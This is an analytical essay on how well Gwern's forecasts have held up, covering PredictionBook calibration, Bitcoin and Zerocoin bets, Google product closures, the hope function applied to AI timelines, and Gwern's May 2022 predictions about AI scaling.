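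Ordinary calibration records are almost useless for testing probabilities this small. PredictionBook accepts only whole percentages, so it can't distinguish 0.05% from 0.4%. The Brier score barely distinguishes such small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.05% scores 0.999, and one who gave it 0.5% scores 0.990, yet that tenfold difference in probability matters to someone deciding how much to pay for a bitcoin. Checking Gwern's calibration at 0.05% would take thousands of similar predictions, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect only one in 2,000 to come true.

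Gwern's bitcoin trading didn't show much foresight. In February 2013 Gwern needed cash and sold 5.79 bitcoins at $31.50, partly to escape a possible bubble. The price reached $266 in April, and Gwern called the sale "not a great testament to my market timing skills".

Five predictions about Zerocoin, a proposed method of making Bitcoin payments anonymous, also went badly. Gwern gave a 65% chance that a separate currency using the method would be running within a year. The first such currency started in 2016, about three years later. Gwern gave 33% and 45% chances that Bitcoin itself would adopt the method within one year and five years, and it never did. If the separate currency launched, Gwern gave a 7% chance that its coins would be worth more than $7 million in total within five years, and a 1% chance that they would be worth more than $7.7 billion. Their value passed $7 million but not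 $7.7 billion.

The average Brier score for these five predictions is 0.32, worse than saying 50% every time. More than half of the total comes from the 7% prediction, and all five depend on how one technology fared, so this is a small and perhaps unlucky sample. An advantage of the sample is that Gwern published all five together, before any of the answers were known.

### The forecasts of Google closures

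Gwern made a much larger set of related forecasts after Google announced in March 2013 that it would close Google Reader, its news-reading service. For *Predicting Google closures*, Gwern collected data on 350 Google products, 123 of which had already closed. The data included how many web pages mentioned each product, whether it made money directly, and whether Google had built or bought it.

An average lifespan calculated only from discontinued products would be too short, because it leaves out those still running. Gwern therefore used survival analysis, a method that can include products whose closing date is unknown. It gave a median lifespan of 2,824 days, or nearly eight years. Gwern used the best model to estimate the products' chances of surviving until March 2018, adjusted some of them by intuition, and entered the results on PredictionBook. Gwern planned to check five years later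 whether these adjustments had improved on the model.

Comparing Gwern's forecasts with the model's would be an excellent test, because both covered the same products over the same period. The forecasts came due more than eight years ago, but *Prediction Markets* still describes the comparison as a plan and gives no score. The raw model output would also need some correction before anyone could score it, because its highest five-year survival figure is 1.34 and a probability can't be more than 1.

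In one earlier forecast, Gwern correctly expected Google's encyclopedia, Knol, to close in 2012 or 2013, but wrongly expected its articles to stay online.

### Weaknesses of the record

Gwern chose which predictions to enter on PredictionBook, and some were very easy, but Gwern took many from other places, including Long Bets, Intrade, a list by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and LessWrong's New Year prediction threads. Easy predictions also tend to go into the highest confidence band, where Gwern reports overconfidence, so they can't have improved the results there enough to hide it, though they would still improve a Brier score.

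Gwern could also judge many of the predictions personally. This matters little for an election, but more for questions of taste. Gwern wrote qualitative predictions about student programming projects in 2010 and 2011, but kept them off PredictionBook after people called the evaluations subjective. Gwern did record predictions for the 2012 and 2013 projects. The Good Judgment Project avoids both this problem and the choice of easy questions, so its ranks deserve more weight than the larger PredictionBook record.

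Many of the predictions have related outcomes. More than 207 of the 1,628 Gwern had made at the time, about an eighth, are about the *Evangelion* films and manga, and a single film can settle dozens of them. Related predictions provide less information about his accuracy than the same number of independent ones. As an illustration, if the 383 judged predictions came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes in the same group, they would provide only as much information as about 174 independent predictions. The standard error in the 70% band would then rise from 5.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

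Predictions that are still open can also distort the results. Suppose Gwern gives each of ten events a 60% chance of happening by 2020, and six of them happen, at different times. By 2012, one or two may have happened, and users can mark those predictions right, but nobody can mark the others wrong until 2020. Every 60% prediction judged by then would have come true, so a well-calibrated forecaster would seem underconfident.

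The effect is reversed for unlikely events. If Gwern gives 3% to something happening by 2020 and it happens in 2012, the prediction immediately counts as a failure at 97% confidence, while similar predictions about events that haven't happened don't count as successes until the deadline passes. This could produce the pattern Gwern reported, with underconfidence in the middle and overconfidence at the top. Only about 30% of Gwern's predictions had been judged at the time of the first summary, so the effect could have been substantial. It can't explain the underconfidence on the Good Judgment Project's entry test, where every question already had an answer.

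The judged predictions are also weak evidence of Gwern's accuracy over long periods. Dillon found that PredictionBook users expected too many things to happen, especially when the due date was far away. He fitted a simple correction to half of the data from users with at least 25 predictions. It lowers a stated probability of 50% to about 45% for predictions that resolve within a year, 35% for those that take one to three years, and 32% for those that take more than five. He suspects that people are reluctant to give very low probabilities to plausible-sounding events in the distant future. Dillon warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, and the group with the longest time spans had only 1,369 predictions. Gwern may have avoided this bias by starting from base rates, but the published summaries don't separate short-term predictions from long-term ones.

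## Gwern's AI predictions and whether general calibration carries over to them

Gwern's AI predictions on PredictionBook are mostly long-term, so few of them can have contributed to the published results. When Gwern had registered about 1,100 predictions, another LessWrong user counted 12 AI questions on which Gwern had given an estimate, with due dates extending about a century ahead. The user mentioned general AI by 2018 and by 2030 but not the probabilities Gwern gave, so the predictions can't be scored from that account. General AI did not arrive by 2018, but it would have been easy to be right by giving it a low probability. None of the five sets of predictions that Gwern singles out in *Prediction Markets* is about AI.

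### Two bets

Gwern's list of personal bets includes two about AI. In October 2016, Gwern offered to bet the economist Robin Hanson $1,000 against $100 that the first AI would not be an "upload", a computer emulation of a human brain. Earlier that year, Hanson had published *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by such emulations. Gwern put the chance that emulation would come first at under 10%. The bet would make Gwern money on average only if that chance was below about 9.1%. Hanson apparently didn't accept, and the offer had no expiry date.

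Ten years later, nobody has emulated a human brain, while neural networks trained on text write most of the code at the leading AI companies. The two of them would still have had to agree on what counts as the first AI, but Gwern was clearly right about which approach was ahead. This probably wasn't a bold view, since few AI researchers were working on emulation.

In March 2024, an anonymous AI researcher bet Gwern $1,000 at even odds that Mira Murati would still be OpenAI's chief technology officer, or hold a higher post there, at the end of 2025. Murati announced her resignation on 25 September 2024, and Gwern won. Gwern listed no probability for this bet. Accepting even odds implies only that Gwern thought she was more likely to leave than stay, and the estimate could have been 55% or 95%. The win is also weak evidence about Gwern's understanding of AI, because there was already reason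 to expect more departures from OpenAI. Four months before the bet, its board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Murati had briefly replaced him until he returned.

### The hope function

A prediction such as "general AI will arrive by 2030" needs revising as the years pass without it. Gwern calculates the size of the revision with the "hope function", which comes from a psychology experiment about searching a desk.

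Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, imagine someone looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that it is in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is there, each drawer is equally likely to hold it. If L₀ is the starting probability and the person has searched i of the n drawers without success, the chance that the letter is anywhere in the desk is

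L = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀)

The chance that the letter is in the next drawer is L divided by the number of drawers left. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, only one drawer remains and both figures are 33%. In a group of 61 students, nobody who received the numerical desk problem solved it, and many thought the chance that the letter was in the desk stayed at 80% however many drawers were empty.

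In a 2011 LessWrong comment, Gwern applied the drawer problem to AI, with years in place of drawers. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI will arrive between 2000 and 2100, with every year equally likely. After eleven years without AI, the chance that it will arrive by 2100 falls only to 89%. If there is still no AI in 2050, the chance is 82%, and in 2090 it is 47%. Gwern used this to answer people who mock AI researchers for decades of failed forecasts. Unless someone was very confident that AI would come early, its failure to appear should lower their confidence only a little.

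Years without AI lower the chance of meeting a near deadline more than a distant one. On the same assumptions, the chance of AI by 2050 starts at 45% and falls to 28% after 26 years without it. Over the same period, the chance of AI by 2100 falls only from 90% to 87%, and the chance that it will arrive in the next year rises from 0.9% to 1.2%.

The result also depends on when the forecaster thought AI was most likely to arrive. Another LessWrong user repeated the calculation with different assumptions about timing. In the table below, every forecaster begins in 2000 with 90% confidence that AI will arrive.

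| Assumed timing | If no AI by 2030 | If no AI by 2050 | If no AI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any year from 2000 to 2100, equally likely | 86% | 82% | 73% |
| Bell curve around 2050, standard deviation 10 years | 90% | 82% | 17% |
| Bell curve around 2050, standard deviation 17 years | 89% | 82% | 52% |
| Same chance every year, average wait 50 years | 83% | 77% | 69% |

If AI still hasn't arrived after 2050, the forecaster with the narrow bell curve must revise their beliefs the most, because nearly all the years in which they expected it have passed.

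Gwern says this analysis loosely inspired a passage in Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). The passage treats each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the start of AI as a field, as a coin toss that might come up "AI". If the yearly chance of success had been 10%, the chance of 56 years without it would have been 0.3%. If the yearly chance had been 1%, it would have been 57%. A long wait is therefore strong evidence against AI being likely in any particular year, but it barely helps distinguish a wait of 200 years from one of two million.

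All these calculations rely only on the fact that AI hasn't arrived yet. A forecaster who used them alone would have become slightly less confident every year up to 2022, while language models were improving rapidly. That progress should have raised the forecaster's confidence, just as finding the letter's envelope in a drawer should make someone more hopeful of finding the letter.

The 90% and the even spread over a century were assumptions for the example, not Gwern's own estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern's follow-up to the 2020 scaling essay, also gives no date of its own. It mentions "all those 2029 AGI forecasts" only to say that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would make them obsolete by damaging the supply of chips. Other forecasters have been more specific. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthropic as expecting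 systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027.

### The May 2022 forecasts

Gwern posted *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* on Reddit in May 2022, two years after OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3. In it, Gwern argued that larger models trained on more data were still improving as fast as before, and listed many expectations for the next two years. Gwern later added comments in square brackets saying how many of these forecasts had turned out. Gwern also linked to a third-party evaluation dated 4 October 2024, which was too early to cover some of the outcomes in the table.

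| Forecast in May 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Video will be the next medium that AI learns to generate | OpenAI showed its video model Sora in February 2024 |
| Somebody will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio were producing whole songs by April 2024 |
| Automated theorem proving may be near a sudden advance | Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2024 |
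| Google's PaLM will remain the largest "dense" model | Larger models with public designs, such as DeepSeek-V3, are not dense |
| Deep learning will take over the analysis of tables of data | "Largely true", in Gwern's view, though specialists deny it |
| The largest vision models will stop falling for doctored images | "Not yet proven", according to Gwern |
| There will be no major progress in self-driving cars | Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025 |
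| China is probably overrated | Chinese companies make the best open-weight models in late 2026 |
| Large firms will not give power users direct access to their models | Google, Microsoft and Meta all did so in 2023 |

None of these forecasts has a probability, so they can't test Gwern's calibration. Suppose seven out of ten such forecasts come true. That would be perfect calibration if Gwern was 70% sure of each, but serious overconfidence if Gwern was 95% sure. The Brier score in the second case would be 0.27, worse than Gwern would get by saying 50% every time. The end of the post makes the forecasts even harder to grade, because Gwern writes that most of what readers are imagining will happen within 10 to 20 years, but that most of it won't happen within two.

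The forecasts about video, music and mathematics were good. Gwern expected that whoever solved video generation would probably keep the trained model private, and OpenAI did so with Sora, although other developers later released theirs. The music forecast had no deadline beyond "at some point". The mathematics forecast began with "Perhaps", and it would deserve more credit if it had given rapid progress a high probability in 2022. But Gwern gave sensible reasons for it, including language models that could write code, step-by-step reasoning in words, and more computing power. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

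Gwern's forecast about model size followed from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and a dense model uses all of them for every token, or piece of text. The study found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter. Gwern concluded that developers would stop making dense models larger and train models of PaLM's size properly. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, fits this well, with 405 billion parameters and about 37 training tokens per parameter. Gwern also thought few people would be able to experiment with such models, but Meta let anyone download this one.

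The total size of models kept growing because developers turned to "mixture of experts" designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gwern had thought these might finally become useful, but doubted the usual design, in which a router sends each token to a few separate sub-networks. Gwern later counted this doubt as correct, arguing that newer models use many small experts and are barely recognisable as the same design. This is generous, since DeepSeek-V3, one of the newer models, still has a router that selects eight of 256 experts for each token.

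Gwern didn't expect "major progress" on self-driving cars, arguing that vehicles wouldn't be able to run the large new models and that the established companies were too cautious to use them anyway. The forecast looked reasonable in October 2023, when California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But by May 2024, Waymo was giving more than 50,000 paid rides a week. Gwern didn't define "major progress", so it is debatable whether this qualified, but the growth over the following year surely did. Gwern had also suggested that solving the problem might take a new startup, whereas Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. Gwern has updated an aside about Japanese hydrogen cars in the same paragraph, but not the forecast.

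Gwern's forecast that China was "overrated probably" is hard to score because it compares China with its reputation, which nobody measured. Gwern was unimpressed by the output of Chinese models but also worried that Chinese researchers had begun to hide their work, which would suggest they were underrated. The forecast looked fairly good in May 2024 but worse in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best public one. Gwern's companion forecast that the United States was "still underrated" has held up better, since the strongest public models in late 2026 are still American and the best Chinese ones are some months behind.

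Some of Gwern's expectations were too optimistic about the technology. Gwern hoped for a larger successor to Gato, a DeepMind model that could play games, chat and control a robot arm, and thought it should also be able to write code and fill in web forms. Gwern allowed that there might be nothing to show after two years, and no such successor appeared. Capable agents came later, but mainly from language models. Gwern also predicted that firms with good agents wouldn't sell access through programming interfaces, because they could make more by selling the equivalent of employees. The leading AI companies now sell access to their agents through such interfaces.

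Gwern considers the forecast about large firms "the most important wrong prediction" in the list. Gwern thought they would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly, and would keep them in the background to improve search results. Six months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the large firms hurried to release competitors. Gwern doesn't "feel bad" about this because nobody, even at OpenAI, foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be.

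That excuse is weak by the standard Gwern applies to other people. In *Prediction Markets*, Gwern criticises experts who say they would have been right if not for some unexpected event, and says that predictions which can't cope with such events "are still wrong". Gwern only needed to leave a reasonable chance that competition would overcome the firms' fear of bad publicity, not to foresee ChatGPT in particular. A stated probability would have let readers check whether Gwern did so.

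The original post predicted at least one surprise that would solve something previously intractable, comparable to the sudden rise of diffusion models for generating images. Elsewhere in the notes, Gwern counts this as a success and thinks the surprise was ChatGPT. But Gwern also describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient website, which is hardly the technical breakthrough the post predicted.

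### Does good calibration on other subjects extend to AI?

Gwern once argued on LessWrong that calibration is a general skill, replying to a user who said they wouldn't trust anybody's calibration in one domain on the evidence of another. Neither Philip Tetlock's study of expert judgment nor other research Gwern had read showed strong differences between domains, Gwern wrote, and Gwern hadn't noticed any among at least 240 judged PredictionBook predictions. Gwern argued that forecasters only need to know how much they know, and can move their probabilities towards 50% when a subject is unfamiliar.

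This advice works for a trivia question with two possible answers, but not for a series of deadlines. Somebody who knows nothing about AI and gives 50% to general AI by 2018 and also by 2030 has given it no chance of arriving between the two dates. To avoid this, a forecaster needs some idea of how AI develops.

Gwern added that a forecaster who was wrong about this would be underconfident in some areas and overconfident in others, and that the errors would "balance out". If so, the overall record would look good even if the AI forecasts were bad. If all 12 of Gwern's AI predictions had been among the 240 judged, and their probabilities had been too low by an average of 20 percentage points, the average error across the whole record would have changed by only one point.

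The user who counted the 12 predictions made the more basic objection that almost none of the AI questions had come due, so Gwern couldn't have noticed a difference even if there was one. The user also pointed out that the questions were closely linked. If general AI had arrived in 2015, the 2018 and 2030 predictions would both have come true at once. The user was right on both points, and the fact that general AI didn't appear by 2018 doesn't change much. The person who had first disagreed with Gwern had no data either, and dropped the argument.

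Better evidence has since come from forecasters with strong general records, and it mostly goes against Gwern. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of difficult competition problems on which the best model then got about 7%. They expected about 13% by June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the actual score was 50%, a level the forecasters had not expected until 2025.

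In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of more recent forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but he predicted a score of only 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and models had reached 94% by September.

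In an older example, a superforecaster on Good Judgment Open gave the computer program AlphaGo only about a 10% chance of beating the Go champion Lee Sedol in their March 2016 match, and another user wondered how much to learn from such a low number. AlphaGo won four games to one. This case alone proves little, because a calibrated forecaster will be wrong on about one in ten such predictions.

Superforecasters and AI specialists also disagree about AGI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a forecasting tournament that asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, while AI specialists, of whom there were only five, gave 9% and 46%. Neither deadline has passed, but given recent progress, the superforecasters' 1% for 2030 looks much too low.

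Knowing about AI doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about it. Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the predictions 352 AI researchers made about particular milestones in a 2016 survey held up rather well. But in a 2022 survey, researchers expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months. Gwern had already accused AI researchers of failing to learn from their wrong predictions in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020).

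The superforecasters' errors are probably related, because one mistaken assumption about the speed of progress would make many AI forecasts too low at once. They are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. Similarly, if Gwern's view of scaling is mistaken, many of Gwern's AI forecasts will be wrong together, however accurate Gwern is about elections.

Gwern's errors in the May 2022 list went in both directions, whereas the superforecasters were consistently pessimistic. Gwern underestimated self-driving cars and large firms' willingness to release their models, but overestimated the progress of Gato and vision models. Gwern made these forecasts mainly by extending recent trends in computing power and model performance, then guessing how companies would respond. Most predictions in the general record started from how often similar things had happened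 before, so Gwern's results on PredictionBook and in the Good Judgment Project provide little evidence of how well the method used for the AI forecasts works.
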